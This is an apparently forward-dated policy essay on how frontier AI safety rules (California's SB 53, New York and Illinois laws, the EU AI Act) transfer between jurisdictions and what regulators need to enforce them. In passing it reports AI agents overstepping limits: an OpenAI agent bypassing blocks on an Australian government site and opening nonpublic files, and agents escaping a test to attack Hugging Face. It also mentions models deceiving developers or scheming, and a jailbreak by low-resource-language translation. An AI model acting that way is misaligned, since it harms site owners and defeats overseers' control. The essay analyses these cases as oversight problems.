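Showing the second form of the effect would require an example of a developer doing something outside the EU that only EU law requires, and starting after the EU required it. Publishing a safety framework doesn't qualify, because several companies did so before the EU code existed. Safeguards are more likely to provide an example. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so if it retrained Heron, the hypothetical office agent, to satisfy the AI Office, customers in Canada would probably get the safer version too. Paperwork is much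 easier to keep separate, because the developer can send its detailed justification to the AI Office and publish only a summary for everybody else.

### The route through companies

Many of the rules were company policies before they became law. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

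SB 53 then made the practice mandatory. Its findings state that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. New York's final law, *S. 8828*, repeats the finding almost word for word. These findings are better evidence of influence than anything linking the American laws to Brussels, because the legislatures stated where the idea came from.

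This route makes laws easier to pass, since companies can hardly call a rule unworkable when they already follow it. But legislators are likely to get mainly what companies have already accepted. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model didn't become a statutory ban in any of the three states. The promise is enforceable under SB 53 only if a company has put it in its own framework. Even then, the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The route also didn't reach every signatory, as the missing Chinese and Western frameworks show.

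Companies also spread rules by using one document for several laws. All three states let a developer include its transparency report in a larger document such as a system card, the description that companies usually publish with a new model. Heron's developer could therefore write one card that met the strictest version of each requirement, including the machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires. Readers in a country with no AI law would get the same card, but not the fuller justification in the EU model report.

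### SB 53's equivalence clause, step by step

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one law by complying with another that is at least as strict. SB 53 has such a clause for incident reporting.

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It needn't require any report to California.
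2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the Office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its own reporting rules, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

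Under the fourth step, a developer can break California law by missing a federal deadline. Suppose the designated federal rule sets a deadline of 72 hours, and a developer that has chosen to follow it reports an incident after five days. The report would have been ten days early under California's ordinary rule, but because the developer chose the federal rule, it has broken both state and federal law. A large developer could face a state penalty of up to $1 million on top of any federal one. The clause also refers to the requirements of the whole designated document, so on a literal reading, breaching an unrelated federal duty might also violate California law.

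Under the clause, California can designate federal guidance as well as law. If it designated a voluntary guideline, a developer could ignore the guideline without penalty, but once the developer chose to rely on it, failing to follow it would be a violation. For now the clause has little to apply to, because the United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents.

New York copied California's clause but requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. This fixes a weakness in California's version, under which the Office might not receive any reports. Illinois extended the clause to its whole act, but the federal rule must then also require independent audits at least equivalent to Illinois's own. A developer therefore couldn't use a federal law that covered only incident reports, even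 to meet the state's incident reporting requirement.

### Accepting another country's law

The three clauses cover only federal rules, so a state cannot use them to recognise EU law. It would have to amend its statute to accept a report written for the AI Office, but a country drafting a new law could name foreign rules from the start.

It would then have to decide what "equivalent" means. An official asked whether the EU code is "equivalent or stricter" would have to answer separately for each kind of incident. The code is stricter than California's law on stolen weights, and none of its deadlines is longer than California's. But it doesn't require California's 24-hour warning when lives are in immediate danger, and it may not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing harm or breaching anyone's security. It also allows more time than New York does for reporting deaths.

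The sensible solution is to recognise the foreign rule for some incidents and keep local duties for the rest. For example, a country could accept the EU report on a stolen model and still require its own 24-hour warning. It should also copy New York's requirement to send the local office every report at the same time, because a foreign regulator's confidentiality rules might stop it from passing the report on.

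If failing to meet the foreign standard violates local law, as in California's fourth step, a local court may have to decide what an EU code means. The local law could treat a finding by the EU's AI Office as strong evidence, but the office may never make one. It would probably be simpler to write the few essential duties, such as the deadline and the contents of the report, into local law and accept the foreign form as a way of meeting them.

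Foreign law also changes. A clause that accepted every future version of the EU code would let the EU change another country's rules, which some constitutions may not allow. A country can avoid this by naming a particular version, but it then has to review each revision. Recognition of another country's rules can also be struck down, as has happened in data protection. The European Commission can decide that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there. The EU's highest court struck down such decisions about the United States in 2015 and 2020, and companies that had relied on them had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

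### Three ways for a copied rule to fail

David Dolowitz and David Marsh, two British political scientists, described three kinds of failed transfer in *Learning from Abroad* (2000). A transfer is uninformed if the borrower doesn't know enough about how the rule works where it came from. It is incomplete if the borrower leaves out something the rule needs, and inappropriate if the borrower ignores differences between the two places.

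When New York copied the incident definition, it had little way of knowing how well it would work. Hochul and the legislature made their agreement before SB 53 took effect, so nobody had seen the definition applied to a real incident. Illinois had only six more months of experience to draw on. A country that copied the definition now would have less excuse for not checking how it has worked in practice.

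New York and Illinois copied California's computing threshold but not its yearly review of whether 10^26 operations still describes the frontier. Their annual reports may recommend changes to the law "if any", which is a much weaker duty. The threshold is already in doubt because Anthropic has disclosed how little computing most of its 2026 models needed. New York also left out whistleblower protection. When developers decide for themselves whether an event was reportable, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that they decided wrongly. The audit requirement could also transfer incompletely if a country copied it without having any qualified auditors.

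The revenue threshold is the most likely to be unsuitable elsewhere. In California, $500 million separates a few very large companies from many start-ups, but in a smaller country it might exempt every local developer. New York's first version avoided this by counting spending on computing instead, partly to cover Chinese companies with powerful models and modest revenues. The right recipient for incident reports depends just as much on the jurisdiction. An early version of California's SB 53 sent them to the attorney general before the recipient was changed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The 72-hour deadline is the least risky of the seven to copy, as long as someone is there to read the reports.

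Deadlines, forms and definitions seem easy to copy, while judgements of acceptable risk, immunity for people who report, and powers of investigation seem to depend on local law. The American state laws support the first point fairly well. New York and Illinois kept California's form and definition unchanged, and they replaced its deadline by changing only a few words. Illinois's whistleblower section fits the second point, because it relies on the state's existing Whistleblower Act and its attorney general's workplace hotline.

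The ban on unreasonable risk fits less well. New York easily copied this judgement of acceptable risk from California's vetoed bill into its own. In both states, the governor rejected it for political reasons, after opposition from industry and before any court had to apply it, so we don't know whether local law would also have stopped it. None of the three laws tried to copy immunity for companies that report or a power to investigate incidents, so they don't show whether either can be copied.

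Three American states are also an easy test of whether rules can be copied, since they share a language, a legal tradition and most of the same companies. Offshore oil regulation is a harder test. Australia could use Britain's "reasonably practicable" standard because its law had a similar general duty of care, while American regulators copied much of the paperwork but had no such duty to enforce.

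## What does a regulator need before the rules work?

A country that copies a frontier AI law also needs a regulator with staff who can judge technical evidence, the power to demand documents, a way to update definitions, independence from developers and politicians, secure handling of secrets, steady funding, and competent outside auditors. Hopkins's conditions for offshore safety cases cover some of these requirements, mainly the need for an expert, independent regulator. Some rules can start before all the requirements are met, because each rule depends on different ones.

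None of the four best-known authorities has everything.

| | EU AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Commerce Department's centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Two positions proposed for SB 53 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent director |
| Money | Part of the Commission's budget | $618,000 a year proposed for SB 53 | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year |
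| Power to demand documents | Yes, backed by fines | None in SB 53 | None | None |
| Power over a dangerous model | The Commission can restrict or recall it | None | None | None |
| Basis | AI Act | SB 53 | Government policy | Government policy and voluntary agreements |

The AISI budget given here is an estimate from the Associated Press, which put the American centre's budget at about an eighth of that amount. The EU figure includes staff who fund research and promote the use of AI, so the number working on frontier safety is much smaller.

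### Staff who can judge the evidence

Safety cases and model reports depend most on expert staff. Without such staff, a regulator can check that Heron's developer filed every section of its report, but can't judge whether two-hour trials of an office agent are useful evidence.

California lawmakers had no estimate of what SB 53 would cost Cal OES when they considered the bill, because late amendments had changed it. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) sets out the governor's proposed Cal OES budget of $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Two of those positions are for running SB 53's channels for incident reports and for developers' summaries of risks from internal use.

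Two people may be enough for the law as it stands. Suppose each works 1,700 hours a year, six large developers each send four summaries a year, and each summary takes 30 hours to study. The summaries would take 720 of the two people's 3,400 hours. If each incident takes 40 hours, they could handle 67 a year in the remaining time, and SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that they may receive almost no reports. But *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed in September, asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition. If the office received 200 reports a year, it would need just over five people.

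*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines what California has to do to put SB 53 into practice. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check it. The report identifies three early choices that will shape the system for years: which companies the rules cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident reports. All three need technical judgement. For example, officials can't work out from the statute alone which incident reports to follow up first.

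*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) first outlined this "trust but verify" approach for the state. Governor Newsom requested the report after vetoing SB 1047. So far, California has developed the trust part of the approach more than the verification part. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen its network of outside evaluators and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

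### Power to ask the next question

A first incident report is usually short and often wrong, so a regulator that can't ask for more information has to accept the company's account. The limits OpenAI set on the Hugging Face investigation are the clearest example.

On 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office gained the power to demand documents, and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers will treat such a request very differently from an informal email, and the record of the exchange will be useful if the case reaches court.

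AISI has far more experience of testing models than the EU office, but it sees only what developers agree to show it. This arrangement has worked fairly well for testing, although AISI cannot insist on enough time to test a model before its release. It would work badly for an investigation, because that is when a company has the most to lose by cooperating.

In California, Cal OES receives the reports and the attorney general enforces the law. The same budget proposed eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement SB 53. That would put four times as many people on enforcement as on receiving reports. Separating the two jobs has some merit, and American aviation does it too. But the enforcers can act only on what they hear about, and SB 53 does not let the two people at Cal OES demand a developer's logs.

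A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission with much broader powers. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's non-partisan fiscal adviser, the commission could conduct investigations and audits, issue emergency orders and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities.

### Power to update definitions

Thresholds and incident lists go out of date fastest. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to create a way to adapt its thresholds, including by replacing computing power with another measure if necessary. SB 53 kept the yearly review, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final law only lets the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, while an earlier version let the attorney general write rules.

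So when officials decided in August that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law, no agency could change the definition. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote for urgency, a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. If the legislature changes the definition in an ordinary bill in 2027, the change will take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack.

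The European Commission can move faster because it can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This seems the better design, though the power to write rules is only useful if an agency uses it, and CISA's cyber rule shows how long that can take. It is also fair to object that elected legislators, rather than officials, should decide which companies a law covers. A legislature could meet most of this objection by letting the regulator add events to the reporting list while keeping for itself the power to cover more companies.

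### Independence from politicians

When politicians control a regulator, government test results are the first thing to become unreliable, because the public can't tell whether a missing result is good, bad or unfinished.

CAISI has lost two directors this year. The first left within days of starting in April, the second resigned a few months later, and the head of its parent institute has been doubling as acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP relied on two former officials who wouldn't be named, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions about the centre.

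An earlier report, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), said in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, citing the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. People whose job is to promote the president's AI policy may therefore decide what happens to findings that embarrass it, though this doesn't prove that anyone has altered a finding.

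Any extra money or attention the centre gains this way will depend on who is in the White House. A memo was enough to dismiss the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, and CAISI could lose its new standing just as easily.

The European arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Britain's Department of Energy had a similar conflict before Piper Alpha.

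A regulator that is independent of ministers should still answer to someone else, such as Parliament. In July 2026 a House of Commons committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI. In September the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The delay may have been only bad administration, but AISI has no founding statute that could give it duties to Parliament, so MPs had to rely on a letter of complaint.

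### Independence from developers

Safety cases suffer most when a regulator gets too close to the companies, because officials must use their judgement to decide whether to accept one. A sympathetic official can approve a weak argument without breaking any rule.

The experts mostly come from a small group of people who know each other. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. None of them did anything wrong, and Cal OES in particular needed the help. But an official who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to be lenient with it. A long ban on taking such jobs would put off many good applicants, because the field has perhaps half a dozen employers. A shorter ban, combined with a rule that no one assesses a company they are negotiating a job with, would probably do more good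 than harm.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would have plenty of expertise and money, but it would have to discipline its own founders.

### Keeping secrets

If developers don't trust a regulator with secrets, they will send it vague reports. A detailed safety case may explain how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon, which safeguard stops it, and how testers got past the previous one.

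SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs developers to a confidential portal run through the state's cybersecurity centre, which has experience with sensitive material. Members of the public use the same portal. The exemption stops rival companies from obtaining the documents through such requests, but it doesn't protect them from theft by a foreign intelligence service.

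NASA protects American pilots who report safety problems by deleting their names. An AI regulator can't protect developers' secrets by deleting their safety cases, because it needs the original if an incident occurs a year later. Officials could instead read the most sensitive pages at the developer's office and take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If the developer later changed even a comma, the code would no longer match, so the regulator could prove that it had read a different version without having stored the text. This protects the secret but slows the work, since an official who needs to check one paragraph has to go back to the developer's office.

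### Money that lasts

Every duty that continues after a model's release depends on stable funding. A government can test one model with a single grant, but it can't maintain an incident record that way or notice that this year's report resembles one from three years ago.

The proposed money for Cal OES's work on SB 53 comes from the state's general fund, where it competes with other spending. The office's emergency telephone system, by contrast, has its own surcharge, currently 41 cents a month on each line. The surcharge has kept the money coming but hasn't guaranteed good results. In 2018 the office expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022 for $132 million, plus $40 million a year to run it. The office has spent $456.6 million since 2019, including running costs, and now expects to finish in 2030.

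The proposed ballot measure would similarly charge AI companies registration fees and annual assessments. The companies could afford these, since a $10 million levy on six developers that had each just passed $500 million in revenue would take about a third of one per cent of the total. But there would be few payers, and if one supplied 40% of the budget, the commission would have to consider its own payroll before ordering that company to stop selling its model. A legislature can reduce this risk by fixing the levy for several years and covering any shortfall from taxes.

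### Who audits the developers, and who pays them

Having private auditors do the checking does not solve the staffing problem, though some governments hope it will. The auditors need much the same skills, and someone in government still has to judge them.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two California laws on third-party AI auditing, StateScoop reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Moses notes that neither law requires a developer to have an audit, and that the registry doesn't start until 2029. Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to finish its groundwork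 for the registry by December 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so its first auditors will probably start work before California's registry opens.

In November the agency recommended much stronger rules, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature would have to enact most of these proposals.

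The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case gives a rough basis for estimating how many auditors this would take. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or around 78 working days in total, for one risk from one model. Suppose five developers each release three models a year, and each model needs a review of that size for each of the EU code's four risks. That makes 60 reviews and 4,680 days, or about 21 people working full-time. Real audits would take longer, because auditors would also have to examine internal records and rerun tests. Even five times as many people, about a hundred, would be a small profession compared with accounting, but developers want to hire the same people and can pay them more.

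Independence is the harder problem. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators, so the profession itself sees the problem. An audit is useful only if the auditor both finds a fault and reports it:

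chance that a fault comes to light = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

An excellent auditor who finds 80% of faults but discloses only half of them, for fear of losing the client, reports 40% of all faults, while a less skilled auditor who finds 50% and discloses 90% of them reports 45%.

There is good experimental evidence that the way auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system. For randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid the fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the old system had tended to report emissions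 just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new system made their reports much more truthful, and the plants then polluted less.

An AI regulator could copy most of this. It could collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. In Illinois, developers will choose their own auditors instead. Repeating AI tests would be harder than repeating smoke measurements in Gujarat, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a model is scheming. The regulator should at least be able to remove bad auditors. One version of California's legislation, according to a California State Assembly analysis, called for procedures to suspend or terminate an auditor's registration.

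SB 813 also gives companies a reason to hire lenient auditors, unless the state checks the auditors' work. According to Moses, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm, so a clean audit may save the company a lot of money in court.

Newsom also asked for advice on placing verification organisations permanently inside the developers' laboratories. Embedded auditors could see internal tests as they happened, including those on models the company never releases. But working alongside the people they audit every day could make them less independent. Rotating them every year or two would help, though new auditors would lack some of the knowledge their predecessors had built up.

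### What a study of 49 countries found

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2003) studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, using data from 49 countries to examine why some have more effective legal institutions than others. They measured effectiveness, which they called legality, with ratings of the courts, corruption, the risk that a government will seize property, and similar factors. Some of the countries had developed their own legal systems, and others had imported theirs. Among the importers, the researchers separated countries that had adapted the foreign law, or whose people already knew its basic principles, from countries where neither was true.

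The countries that had done neither had less effective institutions. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. The proposed explanation is that people use a law, and demand decent courts to enforce it, only if it makes sense where they live. Judges and lawyers also have to understand a law well enough to improve it.

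This study is only limited evidence about AI rules. It covers whole legal systems, many of them imposed by colonial powers, and colonial rule could have weakened institutions for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar law. The researchers couldn't assign laws to countries at random. A country also has much less to absorb in a three-page duty on half a dozen companies than in a civil code.

It is still plausible that experience with other incident reports helps a regulator handle AI ones. New York gave its AI reports to a financial regulator that was already receiving 72-hour reports of cyberattacks on banks, so its staff knew what a bad first report looked like and when to follow up. Before creating a new office, another country could look for an existing one with similar experience, which might be its aviation authority or medicines agency rather than its financial regulator. That office would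 still have to hire people who understood AI, but it would already know how to run a reporting system.

### Should a weak regulator start anyway?

Hardly any country has all seven items, and one that waits for them may never start regulating. There is a good case for starting early, because legislatures seldom pay for officials who have nothing to do. California's administration, for example, asked for two positions at Cal OES because SB 53 had given the office new duties. A legal duty also makes companies keep records that a more capable regulator can read later. And officials learn to judge safety reports largely by reading them and arguing with the people who wrote them.

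*Trust but Verify* argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for the next law. The law's first year gives that argument some support. In September, after the Hugging Face attack had exposed the gap in SB 53's reporting threshold, Newsom asked for advice on changes, and he had recommendations by November. A state with no law would have had no threshold to correct. However, the evidence came from Hugging Face and OpenAI's own announcements, and SB 53's reporting system contributed mainly because its failure was public.

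The argument against starting with a weak regulator is that it can do harm. The public may assume that somebody is checking. A company may feel it has done its duty by filing a report that the office can't understand, when it might otherwise have warned its customers or competitors. If the office has poor security, collecting detailed accounts of how to defeat a model's safeguards gives thieves a new target.

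These objections apply much more to some rules than to others. If nobody reads an incident report for six months, somebody can still go back to it. But if an official approves a safety case without understanding it, the developer can cite that approval to a court, a customer or a worried employee for years. Immunity and official recognition of an audit are also hard to take back. A weak regulator should therefore start with record-keeping, published frameworks and a short list of reportable incidents, and keep the most dangerous technical details at the developer's office until it can protect them. It should not grant approvals until it has staff able to refuse them.

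A legislature could delay the duty to obtain approval until the regulator has, for example, 20 qualified assessors. That would prevent the worst rubber-stamping. But a government that disliked the duty could postpone it indefinitely by hiring too few assessors, so the law would also need a deadline and some consequence for missing it.

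## What can a country do if the developers are all abroad?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was repeatedly blocked by an Australian government statistics site. It bypassed the blocks, opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database. Officials know of no personal Medicare information being accessed. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australia says OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

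Australian investigators can examine the server, but OpenAI holds the agent's instructions and the record of when its staff first noticed the breach. Australia had set aside its plan for mandatory safeguards six months before the breach, so it had no AI-specific reporting duty. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told SBS News (*'Literally terrifying'*) that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

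Other governments are in a similar position. In October Singapore's national security minister, K Shanmugam, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. He said Singapore and many other countries were mainly asking for immediate transparency when something goes wrong, and added that "we are all now dependent on these major tech companies" (AsiaOne, *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning*, 2026).

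A developer's home government can also cut off access. In June 2026, US export restrictions blocked people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. A hospital abroad that relied on one of those models could have lost access for reasons unrelated to its own government's actions.

### What a country can still enforce

Courts seldom collect another country's regulatory fines, so a regulator can usually punish a foreign developer only if the developer has something to lose locally, such as an office, a contract or a market.

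| Lever | Duties it can enforce | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Publishing a safety framework; filing copies of reports sent to other authorities | The developer would rather leave, or never offered the model there |
| Local representative | Keeping documents, answering questions, accepting legal papers | The representative has no logs and no say over the model |
| Public procurement | Prompt notice of incidents, access to logs, tests in the local language | Private customers; a government too small to bargain |
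| Rules on local deployers | Keeping logs, reporting failures, being able to switch the system off | Only the developer can see the cause |

A country can put pressure on foreign developers quickly by restricting access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. The EU AI Act also covers foreign companies that serve the European market. Some companies try to avoid the Act by splitting development and sales between separate entities, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), but this has limited effect because coverage depends on who actually controls the system.

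Italy is a big market within the much bigger EU market. Suppose instead that a developer earns $20 million a year in revenue in a small country, $6 million of it profit. It would probably put up with a duty that cost $1 million a year, but if the duty cost $10 million, it would lose $4 million a year by staying. Even large markets sometimes have to wait for products. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it wasn't available at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area, which both have stricter rules (Information Age, *Is the new ChatGPT agent really a weapons risk*).

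A small country should therefore mostly ask for documents that already exist. A developer that has written a model report for the EU's AI Office can send a second copy with almost no extra work. The AI Act's confidentiality rules restrict what officials may do with the report, but most of the secrets in it belong to the developer, which can choose to share them.

Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act guide* explains that foreign suppliers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. For general-purpose models, the representative must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. This gives officials a local contact and access to the documentation, but it won't help much during an overnight incident if the representative is a law firm that has never seen Heron, the hypothetical office agent, in use.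 A country copying this rule should also require the representative to be able to reach the developer's incident team at any hour.

Procurement is probably the most underrated of these tools. A health ministry that buys Heron can use the contract to require the developer to report incidents within 72 hours and hand over the logs, and can stop paying if the developer refuses. The ministry doesn't need a new law or a definition of a frontier model to do this. But the contract protects only the ministry, so a private clinic using the same model might not be told about an incident.

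Rules on deployers (the organisations that use the model) cover the clinic too, and a local inspector can visit it. Deployers also see failures that the developer may not. They can tell the regulator that Heron looked for a password, though they can't explain why it did.

None of this covers a model that its developer uses only internally. If such a model escaped from a test and attacked someone, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the victim could be in a country where the developer has never sold anything, and that country would have to learn what happened from someone else.

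### Relying on somebody else's review

Few countries can afford the staff to assess a frontier safety case from scratch. Medicines regulators have had this problem for decades and have three ways of using each other's work.

One option is to accept another authority's decision. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU, but under their agreement with it, they issue a matching approval when the European Commission approves a new medicine, normally within 30 days. Their experts also sit on the committee that assesses the medicines, so they know how it reached its view.

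Foreign regulators make hardly any decisions about frontier AI that another country could accept. The UK's AISI tests models but doesn't clear them for sale. The EU's AI Office doesn't approve the model reports it receives, so another country can't treat a filing as EU approval.

Even a foreign regulator's formal approval can be a weak basis for trust. Aviation authorities around the world largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, and it had delegated much of that work to Boeing. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Europe's aviation regulator then did its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

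A lighter review of the same file is more promising. Singapore's medicines regulator aims to finish its review in 60 working days, instead of 270, if at least two foreign agencies it trusts have already approved the drug. The company must supply a foreign agency's full assessment report, so Singapore's reviewers can see that agency's reasoning as well as its decision.

An AI regulator could similarly ask for the EU model report, any outside reviews and the developer's answers to the AI Office's questions. It would then mainly check whether the argument holds in its own country. If this took 15 working days per model, one official could cover 15 models a year. Based on the rough estimate used earlier for auditors, full reviews of the same models would take about 21 people.

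Countries can also review jointly. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together, though each country still made its own decision. For AI, one country could examine the cybersecurity evidence while another tested the model in a shared regional language. Joint review also improves their bargaining position. A developer that makes $6 million in profit in each of five countries would have good reason to accept a single joint review costing $10 million, since the five together bring in $30 million. The drawback is that thieves could steal the file by breaking into the least secure of the five offices.

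### What has to be redone locally

A safety case holds only within its stated scope, and using the model in another country can fall outside that scope. Some of the evidence will still apply. If Heron can't design a dangerous pathogen in Canada, it almost certainly can't in Kenya either. Evidence about refusals, safeguards and the damage an incident would cause is less likely to apply in a new country.

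Language is the easiest of these to test. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests far more often when they translated them into Zulu and other languages with little training data. Suppose Heron refused all 300 dangerous requests in its developer's trials, but only six of them were in the local language. The same rule that gave a 1% limit for 300 clean trials gives

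1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

so the trials can't rule out that Heron complies with more than a third of such requests in that language. Writing 300 varied requests would take a few local speakers perhaps a week or two, and a clean result would bring the limit back to 1%.

Checking infrastructure takes more work, because somebody has to visit a sample of users and compare what they have with what the safety case assumes. Heron's developer might argue that a stolen password is of little use because most companies also require a code from the employee's phone. That part of the argument fails if local hospitals share one permanent password per ward. A monitor that needs a constant internet connection may also fail where the connection is unreliable.

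The case may also assume that customers can reach the developer quickly and that the developer can stop Heron within ten minutes. A regulator can test this with a drill in which a nurse rings the emergency number at 3 a.m. local time to report a problem, while the ward carries on without Heron. If nobody at the other end speaks the nurse's language, the ability to stop Heron within ten minutes is of little use. The health system's response affects the top-level risk as well, because an outbreak that one country would contain in a week could spread for a month in another.

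### How incident reports can cross a border

The best legal route for a confidential report is Article 78 of the EU AI Act. It requires officials to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information, including what developers tell the AI Office. Its fifth paragraph lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this route because the AI Office may receive information that American officials need.

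No such arrangement on AI seems to be public yet, but officials could model one on those the EU's medicines agency has long had with regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Australia. Under the paragraph, the Commission "may" share a report but doesn't have to. The recipient must also be a "regulatory" authority, which might exclude a government testing institute with no legal powers, so a country should consider this when choosing the recipient.

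Article 78's confidentiality rules also don't affect the authorities' rights or obligations to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office therefore seems able to warn a country that has no confidentiality arrangement, provided it leaves out the secrets.

American state laws offer foreign governments less. California's list of who may receive an incident report includes the federal government but no foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' assessments of internal use.

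International bodies have worked mostly on formats and methods:

| Channel | What it covers now | Does it carry confidential incident reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 78 | Information that EU authorities hold | It can, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| OECD framework | A standard form for describing incidents and hazards | No |
| G7 reporting process | Developers' own accounts of how they manage risk | No |
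| Network of government AI institutes | Methods for testing models | This isn't part of its published work |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | It carries confidential information, but only between member companies |

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published its AI incident reporting form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 questions, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing systems. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The severity scale starts at "hazard", an event that could plausibly have led to harm, so the form can also be used to report near misses.

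The date, country, developer and model name are all optional on the form. This makes sense when anyone can fill it in, since a patient may not know which company trained the model. It would be a poor choice for reports from developers, and the OECD paper expects authorities to make more questions compulsory where that suits them. The OECD's public incident monitor was drawing on news reports at the time, so a country couldn't use it to learn of incidents that nobody had published, though there were plans to let people submit their own reports.

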